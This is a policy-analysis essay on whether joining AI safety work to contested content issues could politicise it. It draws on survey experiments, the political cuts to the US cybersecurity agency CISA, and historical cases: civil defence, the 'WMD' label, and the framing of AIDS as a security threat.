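When surveys ask people to weigh AI safety against speed, majorities in both parties favor safety, again with a gap between the parties. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said yes. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American technological competitiveness and so had no obvious reason to want that answer. The question combines safety with data security, which few people oppose, so it is unclear how much of the support was for each. *Voters Prioritize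 AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), by the polling firm Change Research, reports a clear party difference when stricter rules would mean losing the lead to China, though a majority of all voters still preferred the rules.

The American pattern may not hold elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it. When participants compared sets of rules, they preferred safety to innovation, governments to private bodies, and international rules to national ones.

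### Why AI has not yet divided voters

A party that wanted to make AI a partisan issue would need a message that persuaded its own supporters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, looked for one in a late-2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined elements of both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

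Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but made no clear difference to willingness to sign. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3 points.

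So a message can win agreement while making people less inclined to act on it. Surveys that ask only whether people approve of a broad agenda can miss this effect. The results may also explain why politicians have mostly left AI alone, since none of the three statements produced more activists than showing no statement did. Few people act in any case, and only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website.

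Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects by political ideology. The statements also moved people towards the middle, because optimists responded more to the pessimistic message and pessimists to the optimistic one. But every statement was about jobs and the economy, with no accusations of company censorship or "woke" chatbots. AI became a partisan story in 2024 because of the Gemini pictures, not a forecast about employment. The experiment shows that AI's economic effects are hard to turn into a partisan fight, but it did not test whether rules about AI content would be easier to politicize.

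The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the research with two grants, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary. Neither funder has an evident interest in how Americans label AI risk.

A follow-up about two months later, with 2,991 of the participants, found no remaining effect on their policy preferences. One statement seldom changes a person's mind for long. Repeated news coverage may do more. In the Annenberg surveys, for example, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. It rose in both parties, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

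In the Annenberg surveys, the two answers that people gave about AI's overall effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 among those who answered both times. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Ordinary carelessness in answering surveys explains part of the gap between 0.64 and 1, but many people also seem to be still making up their minds. An early association with a popular or divisive subject could therefore matter more for AI than it did in the climate experiments.

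### The missing experiment on the word "safety"

Much of this evidence favours a broad agenda, but the everyday harms in the message tests mostly concerned jobs and children. Bias, misinformation and offensive images were not among the six MaxDiff themes or the present problems listed in the Engagious script. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about bias and misinformation, and in their second study also asked them about support for AI policies, but their article gives results only for how people rated AI's risks and benefits. A campaigner who cites these studies to defend a label that also covers contested content rules is relying on the popularity of other subjects.

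No published experiment appears to have varied the word "safety" while keeping the policy the same. The closest are studies by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The studies compared public reactions to several names to learn how the movement should present itself. According to a summary of *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people generally liked specific causes such as "AI safety" and "pandemic preparedness" better than the broader names. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, did consistently worse than the other terms, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well.

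The phrase "AI safety" thus did not put off the general public. But the studies compared it with the names of philosophies and movements, not with the alternatives someone titling a bill would have to consider, such as "AI security" or a new term. People who like the phrase may also have very different things in mind, from bioweapons to a child's conversations with a chatbot.

An experiment to settle this would need at least four groups. Everyone would read about the same programme, which tests whether AI models help people make weapons. Half would see it called "AI safety" and half "AI security". Within each half, some people would also read that the programme covered offensive images. Comparing the groups would show whether the name changes support, whether including offensive images does, and whether including them reduces support more under one name than the other.

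Such an experiment would have to be large. If about 70% of people support the tests, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to detect a five-point difference with reasonable confidence. To detect it among Republicans alone, who make up about a third of voters, they would need around 4,000 in each group, or 16,000 in all. That is one and a half times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. This helps explain why a poll of a thousand likely voters can't show how changing one word affects support within one party.

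## How a dispute over speech reached the US cybersecurity agency

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, to protect federal computer networks and help the owners of power plants, dams and election systems defend theirs. The agency also did a little work on election misinformation, which by 2025 the White House was citing as a main reason to cut CISA's budget. This case comes closest to testing whether a contested content issue can reduce political support for technical security work, although several other things were happening to the agency at the same time.

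### A small part of a technical agency

Members of both parties supported CISA in its early years because they saw cybersecurity as a national security matter, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Democrats worry over Trump funding priorities for CISA's disinfo efforts*. Most of the agency's work was technical. Staff looked for intruders in government networks, warned about software flaws and staged mock attacks to find weaknesses before real hackers did. They also tested election equipment and ran exercises in which local officials practised responding to a bomb threat or a sudden disinformation campaign, as Karnowski and Smyth (2025) describe in *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries*.

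CISA's misinformation work consisted mostly of contact with social media companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic and before the 2020 election, the agency regularly told them about false or misleading posts. Some posts came from foreign governments and others from people in the United States. A government warning about an American's post is much harder to defend than one about a foreign government's fake account. According to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026), Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says congressional Republicans originally asked for the effort.

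Brandon Wales, the agency's former executive director, told Congress in January 2025 that this work had cost about $2 million out of a budget of $3 billion. Few employees did the work. The administration later laid off nearly two dozen people involved in election defence, out of a workforce of around 3,000, and some of them probably had other duties.

### From the 2020 election to the charge of censorship

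CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election had been stolen, and Trump dismissed him. Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, writes that this made election security one of the agency's most politically sensitive jobs. CISA's budget still never fell between the agency's creation and Trump's return to office.

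In June 2023 a Republican-led House subcommittee made a broader accusation, reporting that CISA had "facilitated the censorship of Americans directly" and through outside groups, according to Fox News' *Democrats tried to censor Big Tech censorship testimony*. The subcommittee examined the agency's work before the 2020 and 2022 elections, so some of the alleged censorship took place while Trump was president. CISA replied that it had never had a censorship programme.

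Opponents made a similar charge in a lawsuit that began in Missouri, and in 2023 CISA started to pull back from its contacts with the platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court sided with the Biden administration because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. It did not decide whether such contacts could violate the right to free speech.

By then the dispute had reached other cybersecurity legislation. In July 2023 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican and one of CISA's harshest critics, proposed an amendment that would have added his *Free Speech Protection Act* (2023) as a new title to a bill on the security of the federal government's own computers. In 2024 Paul called for the agency's abolition, and other Republicans tried to cut its budget by about $35 million, a little over 1%. The charge of censorship had therefore hurt CISA only slightly in Congress before Trump returned.

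### The cuts

In 2025, the new administration paused CISA's election security programme and placed some of its staff on leave. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that by April the administration was planning to remove about 1,300 people from the agency. They connected the plan with White House anger over CISA's supposed role in suppressing conservative views.

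In May the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million, or about 17%. Russell Vought, the budget director, told Congress that the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". He also complained of poor management and of offices that duplicated state programmes. Ending all of its work on misinformation would have saved about $2 million, less than 0.5% of the proposed cut.

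The accusation also covered employees whose jobs had little to do with misinformation. Vought described offices for "external engagement", such as international affairs, as part of the censorship "hub". In October the administration laid off nearly everyone in the division that dealt with infrastructure companies, foreign governments and universities. A federal judge ruled the layoffs invalid in December, and CISA rehired the staff, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

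Republicans and Democrats in Congress favoured cutting the agency's budget by $134 million instead of the $491 million the administration proposed, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Mark Amodei, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee that handles the department's budget, asked what the administration had based its figure on. But the agency could lose staff without a vote in Congress, and nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, left through layoffs, buyouts and resignations.

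In April 2026 the White House asked for a further $707 million cut to CISA in its *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Another budget document implied a cut of about $360 million. The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026) explains the smaller figure as the net effect after transfers and new hires, while CyberScoop thought the two documents might have used different starting points. The proposal would have left CISA with about $2 billion, down from roughly $3 billion when Trump returned to office.

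The request came as AI models were becoming able to find and exploit software flaws. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, other agencies got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but CISA did not. Former officials feared that CISA could no longer prepare banks and utilities for AI-assisted attacks, though even before the cuts some experts had doubted how well the agency protected them.

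CISA has "security" in its name, and its early supporters valued it as part of national security. That did not protect it once its opponents associated it with policing speech. The case suggests that a security label may not keep work on catastrophic AI risk out of party politics.

### Other explanations for the cuts

Trump's quarrel with Krebs may explain much of the White House's hostility toward CISA. Someone familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the name "CISA" reminds Trump of "some guy he'd never heard of" who praised the security of the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and called for a Justice Department investigation of him, according to Security Boulevard's *Trump Proposes Cutting CISA Budget by $491 Million*.

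Trump's grudge against Krebs is hard to separate from the dispute over speech, because Krebs angered him by publicly contradicting a claim about an election. An agency that only repaired networks would have had fewer occasions to contradict him. The grudge also explains Trump's behaviour better than that of Congress, because the House subcommittee's complaints extended to the 2022 election, two years after Krebs had left.

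General cuts to government are a stronger alternative explanation. The White House (2025) wanted to cut non-defence spending by 23% in 2026, so CISA's 17% cut was below the average. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was also removing staff across the government. Several other technical bodies faced large cuts for reasons unrelated to speech.

| Body | Budget year | Proposed cut | White House's main reasons |
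|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 2027 | $707 million | Censorship, poor management, duplication |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2027 | $993 million | Climate and diversity work |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response | 2027 | $356 million | Took on too much during COVID-19 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | 2026 | $408 million | Non-essential research |
| Airport security screening | 2026 | $247 million | Failed audits, intrusive searches |

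The preparedness administration is the most useful comparison, because it coordinates the federal response to health emergencies and develops medical defences against biological attack. The White House argued that it had strayed from its mission and needed to "refocus", much as it said of CISA, but did not accuse it of censorship. Evidently, a body that works on catastrophic risk can face a large cut even if it has never worked on misinformation.

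But CISA did much worse than the rest of the Department of Homeland Security. The 2026 proposal would have raised the department's discretionary budget by 65%, according to MeriTalk. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting the department's budget by 3.3% and CISA's by about 30%, or 15% if the smaller figure is right. The difference partly reflects the administration's preference for border enforcement, which received most of the 2026 increase. Still, a general wish to save money would not explain why the White House singled out CISA for larger cuts.

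Officials may also have used the censorship charge to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. In *Ending Weaponization of the Federal Government*, a fact sheet for the 2026 budget, the White House accused ten agencies and programmes of abusing their power. It attacked the firearms bureau over gun rules and the tax service over its treatment of conservatives. CISA's critics might have found another objection even if the agency had never contacted a social media company.

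Opposition to election security itself explains some of the cuts. In March 2025 the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped state and local election officials. The FBI disbanded a task force on foreign influence operations. Karnowski and Smyth found that CISA was largely absent from several states' elections that November. But the laid-off election staff were a tiny fraction of the people who left CISA. The agency also lost specialists who staged mock attacks on computer systems, and opposition to its election work does not obviously explain their removal.

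These explanations are compatible with each other and with spillover. The most plausible account is that Trump already disliked CISA, his administration was looking for cuts, and the misinformation work gave his officials a reason that many Republicans would accept. The budget figures can't show how much each contributed.

### A law with the same initials

Better evidence of spillover comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, CISA. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or with the government. It is three years older than the agency and does not deal with misinformation. Congress let it lapse on 1 October 2025.

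Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, had repeatedly blocked its renewal. His own draft would have banned federal employees from censoring protected speech, including by labelling it disinformation. Two people in the industry thought his real objection was to the agency, according to Axios' *Congress puts up last-minute roadblocks for cyber threat info-sharing* (2025).

Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters that some colleagues mistook renewing the law for renewing the agency. "I've often heard the chair conflate the two," he said, according to CyberScoop's *Sen. Peters tries another approach to extend expired cyber threat information-sharing law* (2025). He therefore gave his renewal bill a different name, the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act.

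This closely resembles the association mechanism, and the rival explanations for CISA's budget cuts don't explain it well. Renewing legal protections for companies was not about saving money or running elections. The president's grudge was not the obstacle either, since his administration lobbied senators to renew the law.

But Peters was Paul's opponent in the dispute, and Paul may have understood the difference well. His spokesperson said a longer renewal would need "robust free speech protections", which suggests he was using a popular law to get something else he wanted. His draft would also have made companies tell customers when they shared personal data, so he seems to have had some objections to the law itself. The wider fight over the government shutdown also delayed renewal.

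A new name might help a senator who has confused the law with the agency, but it would not stop one who is using the law as leverage. Congress has since extended the law for short periods. The most recent extension, in September 2026, moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

### After the misinformation work ended

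CISA says it ended its misinformation work before Trump returned to office. In May 2025 Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, told senators that the department had "eliminated those functions" and that the agency was "back on mission", MeriTalk reported. At the same hearing she defended the $491 million cut to the agency's funding, which suggests that the misinformation work was not the only reason for the cut.

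A year later the White House repeated its accusation in nearly the same words and proposed ending programmes that CISA had already closed. Dropping the contested work had not regained the administration's support. That doesn't prove that dropping it was useless, because the cuts might otherwise have been larger, and the agency could not change what Krebs had said in 2020.

The House was more willing to support the agency, including part of its election work. In January 2026, a House-passed spending bill included $20 million for CISA to fill critical vacancies and called for it to restart its election security programme, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*. Republicans controlled the House, so many of them were evidently willing to accept federal help with protecting elections, even though their party objected to federal warnings about online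 posts. An agency under pressure to "refocus" may therefore give up more of its work than its critics in the legislature require.

CISA has recovered somewhat in 2026. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), about a quarter of the number who had left. The agency has also begun building a classified system to judge which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. The 2027 budget would move the office for countering weapons of mass destruction into CISA, along with BioWatch, a programme for detecting biological attacks. So the White House was willing to give the agency more work on catastrophic risk while still accusing it of censorship.

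Staff shortages and growing fear of cyberattacks are the more likely causes of this recovery. The end of the misinformation work is an unlikely one, because CISA had dropped that work more than a year earlier. New recruits can't immediately replace the experience and contacts of the people who left. In August 2026 Thompson and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine what the cuts had done to CISA. In their letter, they noted that little was known about whether the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

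If an AI institute handles both weapons tests and contested content, the timing of a split between the two may matter as much as the split itself. CISA stopped its misinformation work only after opponents had made that work notorious, and they could keep citing the agency's actions in 2020 long after the work ended.

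## Three older cases of joined issues

The CISA dispute is recent, and the agency could still recover or shrink further. Three older cases are old enough that we can see what happened over decades. American officials combined preparation for nuclear attack with preparation for floods and hurricanes. Diplomats grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under one name. In 2000 the United Nations Security Council began treating AIDS as a threat to security.

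### Civil defence and natural disasters

Civil defence prepares civilians to survive an enemy attack, for example with shelters, air-raid wardens and evacuation plans. In the United States it also had other, disputed tasks from the start. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Civilian Defense in May 1941 under Fiorello LaGuardia, the mayor of New York, who wanted it to concentrate on military matters. Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, ran its volunteer programmes and hoped to improve health, education and help for the poor. LaGuardia called this "sissy stuff", according to *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014). Early in 1942 members of Congress attacked her for hiring a friend who was a professional dancer, and she resigned.

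The scandal did little lasting damage to the office's main work. Its new volunteer corps had recruited 10 million people by the end of 1943. Some of them later worked on the health and welfare projects that LaGuardia had disliked. But Japan had just attacked Pearl Harbor, so Americans would probably have volunteered in large numbers whatever the First Lady did.

The link with natural disasters became much stronger after the war, mainly because the states wanted it. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, a year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic device. According to Roberts, states could not use federal money under the act for their own equipment or staff, so they had to pay for a programme against an attack that might never come. Governors had more immediate worries, such as hurricanes. In 1953 the federal government made its civil defence agency responsible for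 natural disasters too, and by 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia let their civil defence programmes handle them. Roberts thinks national leaders accepted this because it was hard to win support for a programme against foreign attack unless it was also useful day to day.

The arrangement kept local organisations busy but produced few shelters. In March 1960, reports from 35 states and 66 cities listed only 1,565 home fallout shelters, 25 of them in North Carolina. By October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, the public shelter spaces found and licensed under a federal survey could hold 2.8% of the state's people. The historian Frank Blazich, whom Roberts quotes, read North Carolina's newspapers from the period and found that residents did not dwell on the lack of shelters. They seem to have cared more that the state could communicate and coordinate in a crisis.

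Natural disasters also let the public judge civil defence, which sometimes hurt support for it. Portland, Oregon, had trained volunteer firefighters, practised evacuations and built a second command centre outside the city. In October 1962 a storm killed 40 people, and the city's warnings and communications worked badly. The council closed the programme the next year, including its preparations for war, though the fire and police services took over the command centre and evacuation routes. When Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the nuclear physicist Edward Teller argued that a city unprepared for a storm could not be ready for a nuclear attack. City officials replied that they had warned people adequately. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the civil defence director said his organisation had passed its hardest test in the Bel-Air fire.

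### "Dual use" and the Federal Emergency Management Agency

Under President Nixon, preparing for attacks and natural disasters together became official federal policy, known as "dual use". Nixon's budget requests for civil defence were also the lowest up to that time. But funding had already begun to shrink under President Johnson, so the low requests do not show that dual use reduced support for nuclear preparation. Roberts finds that cities turned to preparing for natural disasters as people lost faith in civil defence against war, so combining the two was partly a response to declining support.

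Supporters of dual use told Congress in the mid-1970s that firefighters, police officers and hospital staff would improve their skills in ordinary disasters, and that the country would not need a separate and costly force for nuclear war. Ford administration officials clashed with the states over whether the federal government should pay for dual-use programmes. By 1981 Congress had passed a compromise that let states spend civil defence money on natural disasters as long as this did not detract from preparing for an attack.

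In 1979 President Carter combined the civil defence agency with several disaster offices to form the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *Three Minutes to Midnight*, a thesis on civil defence in this period, describes how FEMA told Americans to plan for both attacks and disasters. FEMA also planned to move people out of likely target areas before an attack. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defence over seven years, much of it for these evacuations. Congress provided far less, and many communities refused to take part. Dual use had kept the organisations in existence, but it did not persuade legislators to pay for the nuclear half of the work.

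Historians and emergency managers disagree about whether this record was a success. The historian Dee Garrison subtitled her 2006 book "Why Civil Defense Never Worked", and the harshest histories treat the programme as propaganda to frighten Americans into supporting Cold War policies. Roberts grants that it would have offered little protection in a nuclear war, but counts it as a modest success because it drew in volunteers and created local organisations that still exist in other forms. These judgements are compatible, since Roberts bases his on participation rather than protection.

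*How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* makes a different complaint, that governors and emergency managers diverted money meant for nuclear war and national mobilisation to natural disasters. Roberts describes much the same behaviour and admires it. The complaint is strongest if Congress would otherwise have spent the money on nuclear preparation, but Congress's response to Reagan's plan suggests it would not have. Still, the shift probably left fewer people whose main job was to think about a major war.

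### When terrorism took over

Natural disasters dominated FEMA's work by the mid-1990s. Its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had embarrassed the government, and in 1993 FEMA got its first director with experience in emergency management. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994 and moved the remaining provisions into disaster-relief law.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the priorities reversed. In 2003 FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for firefighters, police and other first responders went to programmes focused on terrorism. Yet 30 of the 36 abilities that the department wanted them to develop were useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Grant rules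 could also lead to odd purchases, and Roberts cites a $256,643 armoured truck with a rotating turret acquired by the police in Fargo, North Dakota.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast a month after that report and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA was slow to deliver help, and its critics blamed the emphasis on terrorism. The White House review of the response concluded that federal, state, local and private organisations needed to integrate their plans. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA more independence within the department and returned some of its responsibility for preparedness.

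The emphasis on terrorism was only one cause of the failure. Floodwalls built by federal engineers collapsed, FEMA's director had little experience with disasters, and the city evacuated many of its poorest residents too late or not at all. Still, the grant figures show that two issues handled by the same department may not get similar priority, even when they require mostly the same skills.

A security agency can also struggle to win local support. Roberts cites Peter May and colleagues, who criticised homeland security for failing to build a strong constituency among state and local governments or first responders. Civil defence had done better because mayors and governors could use it for their own purposes. Federal officials later criticised local intelligence centres for using homeland security money for their own purposes, to investigate ordinary crimes.

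### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under one name

The first official definition of "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) had an administrative purpose, which was to establish which weapons fell outside the remit of the United Nations commission for conventional arms. After the Second World War, the United Nations had a separate commission for atomic energy. In 1948 the conventional arms commission adopted a definition, drafted by the United States, that covered atomic weapons, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

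This put very different dangers in one category. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people. The sarin nerve gas that a religious sect released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13. A contagious biological weapon might kill more people than either, or almost none if it failed to spread. The main thing the weapons had in common in 1948 was that diplomats considered them unlike ordinary guns and bombs.

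Governments made most progress on banning chemical and biological weapons when they dealt with them separately. Talks on a joint ban were going slowly in 1968, when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The biological weapons treaty opened for signature in 1972 and the chemical weapons treaty in 1993. The earlier treaty was easier to break because it created no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The chemical treaty has an international organisation that inspects factories and oversees the destruction of stockpiles.

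American officials used the joint label "WMD" much more after the Cold War, when they worried that hostile states or terrorists might acquire any of these weapons. It gave them one name for programmes against several dangers. In *Adversary Use of NBC Weapons* (nuclear, biological and chemical), Reichart (2001) complained that the term reinforced American planners' view of chemical and biological arms as weapons of last resort, which an enemy would probably save until its regime was about to fall. He considered adversaries' use of these weapons a neglected challenge. If he was right, grouping chemical and biological arms with the atomic bomb had not made planners take them more seriously, because planners also came to think they were less likely to be used on the battlefield.

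### How American law widened the term

In 1994 Congress adopted a much broader definition for criminal cases. It covers weapons that use toxic chemicals, disease or dangerous radiation, but also any "destructive device", which in American law includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. The table applies three definitions to the pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013.

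| Definition | What it covers | The Boston bombs |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations commission, 1948 | Atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable effect | Outside |
| US military | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that can cause great destruction or mass casualties | Outside |
| US criminal law, since 1994 | The same kinds of weapon, plus bombs, grenades, mines and some rockets | Inside |

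Prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction. The wide definition helps them because the charge carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, or death if the attack killed someone. But it means the government uses one phrase for both a home-made bomb and a weapon that could destroy a city. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, treats the conflicting usage as a problem for agencies that have to work together.

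The 1994 definition of a weapon of mass destruction set no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover nearly any explosive. A minimum like the one in California's SB 53 would have excluded the Boston bombs. The statute clearly diluted the term, but it is hard to find evidence that anyone took nuclear weapons less seriously as a result. Most people know that a pressure-cooker bomb is different from a nuclear weapon, even when the law uses the same term for both.

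### What happened to the term over Iraq

The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested mainly on weapons of mass destruction. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer that year that officials had settled on this as the core reason because everyone in the government could agree on it. A broad label appeals to a political coalition in the same way, because people with different reasons for wanting a policy can all support it under one name.

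The label also hid differences in the evidence. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and in 2002 most American intelligence analysts believed that it still had some. They agreed less about nuclear weapons, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq had restarted a serious nuclear programme. A speaker who said that Iraq had "weapons of mass destruction" could therefore rely on the widely shared belief about chemical weapons while listeners imagined a nuclear explosion. In 2004, Jessica Mathews, Joseph Cirincione, George Perkovich and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued that combining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons into one threat had distorted the judgement of whether a war was worth fighting.

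Reichart thought the label made planners underestimate the chance that an enemy would use chemical or biological weapons, while the Carnegie scholars thought it made the public overestimate how much damage the less destructive weapons could do. Both errors are possible when one term covers dangers that differ in likelihood and severity.

After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons programmes, only some old chemical munitions. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" had become so common that the American Dialect Society chose it as word of the year for 2002, according to Fandom's *Weapons of mass destruction*. A year later Lake Superior State University put it on a list of terms banished for overuse and misuse.

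Besides damaging the phrase, the false claim about Iraq's weapons made it harder to win support for a response to real chemical weapons in Syria. In August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of Syrians, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action in principle. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272. Members had other reasons to hesitate, including a decade of costly wars and doubts about what bombing would achieve.

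Support for preventing nuclear terrorism held up better. President Obama brought together leaders from more than 40 countries in 2010 to discuss securing nuclear material, and he held three more summits over the next six years. The loss of trust seems to have affected proposals for war and claims based on secret intelligence more than it affected routine work on locks, guards and inspections. American agencies also kept the term, so a label can evidently survive in offices and job titles long after the public stops trusting it. Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues (2021), in *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century*, wanted the government to write a new strategy under the old name because its last national one predated Saddam Hussein's fall.

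### AIDS as a threat to security

AIDS was part of another political alliance before anyone called it a security threat. In the 1980s many Americans blamed gay men for the disease, and some doctors and nurses discriminated against them. Gay organisations joined liberal parties and health professionals to demand a response that protected patients' rights. Public health officials had a practical reason to agree, because people who feared being publicly identified would avoid testing. Smith and Whiteside (2010), in *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*, credit this approach with helping to contain the epidemic in Western countries. New infections in the United States fell from about 130,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991.

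Fear of the disease and the deaths of friends must also have changed people's behaviour, so the rights campaign doesn't explain all of the change. But the case is a useful exception to the idea that a serious issue should never be joined to a controversial one. Gay rights sharply divided Americans in the 1980s, yet protecting patients' privacy was also a way to find infections sooner.

The security argument became prominent in 2000, when most people dying of AIDS lived in Africa and could not afford treatment. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wanted the Security Council to discuss the epidemic. Russia and China reportedly resisted at first, and their representatives sat through the first meeting in silence. Vice President Al Gore chaired that meeting and warned that the virus weakened armies and the institutions that keep order. In July the Council adopted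 Resolution 1308, which stated that the pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Its practical measures mostly concerned the health and training of UN peacekeepers.

Supporters of this approach hoped to reach more powerful officials. The political scientist Dennis Altman pointed out in 2003 that a health issue belongs to one ministry, often a weak one, while a security issue almost inevitably moves up a government's agenda. Richard Feachem and Peter Piot, who led two of the main international organisations fighting AIDS, also called it an exceptional national security threat. They wanted governments to act out of self-interest if compassion was not enough.

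### How much of the money came from the security argument

Large sums followed. In 2001 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked for a "war chest" of $7 billion to $10 billion to fight the disease. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the next year President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion to a new American programme, PEPFAR. PEPFAR started 66,700 Africans on treatment in 2004, and by 2011 it was supporting treatment for 3.9 million.

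AIDS funding rose after Resolution 1308, but treatment was also becoming much cheaper and activists were demanding it for poor countries. According to Smith and Whiteside, a year's drugs for one patient cost more than $25,000 at first, about $10,000 by 2000 and less than $100 by 2010. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, showed that clinics in poor countries could treat patients successfully. Overall aid budgets were also rising, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003. At the General Assembly's special session on AIDS in 2001, 189 countries made a commitment, though little was said there about security. The security argument probably brought the issue to the attention of leaders who would otherwise have ignored it, but it can't by itself explain most of the funding.

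The evidence for the argument was also weak. Smith and Whiteside report little evidence of a link between a country's HIV rate and its security. Some writers had suggested that children orphaned by AIDS would become recruits for rebel or terrorist groups. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins, who reviewed such claims for UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, warned that the claimed link between AIDS, orphans and terror was spreading regardless of the evidence.

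*The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a history based partly on 27 interviews, starts before 2000 and is more favorable to the security approach. It describes how Uganda and Thailand treated the epidemic as a security matter early, with good results. It also reports hazards, including the likely spread of HIV by UN peacekeepers in Cambodia. The history suggests that a security approach can work when a government applies it to its own epidemic, which is different from persuading rich countries to fear an epidemic abroad.

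### Elbe's gains and dangers

Stefan Elbe, a political scientist at the University of Sussex, gave the best-known analysis of this choice. Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, accepted that the security argument could attract attention and money. He then described several ways in which it might harm the people it was supposed to help:

- It could move responsibility from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the liberties of people with HIV.
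- Governments might help only when they saw a national interest in doing so, instead of acting from altruism.
- States could give treatment to their soldiers and elites first, because these groups keep the state secure.
- Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could undo efforts to make people less afraid of those who have it.

Elbe did not think that securitization theory could settle whether the gains were worth these dangers. In an article for a French research institute, however, he wrote that people needed to recognise the security side of AIDS to understand the pandemic and respond on a large enough scale. He added that armed forces were a high-risk group that spread the virus, so they could help reduce its transmission. In *Virus Alert* (2009), he returned to the political dangers and argued that the security approach also changes what governments think security policy is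 for.

PEPFAR gives some evidence against the most serious of Elbe's fears. Armies did not take over the programme, and it could not have reached millions of patients if it had served mainly soldiers and officials. The second danger he described is harder to dismiss. A donor that pays because it feels threatened has less reason to continue once the threat seems smaller, even if patients still need drugs every day.

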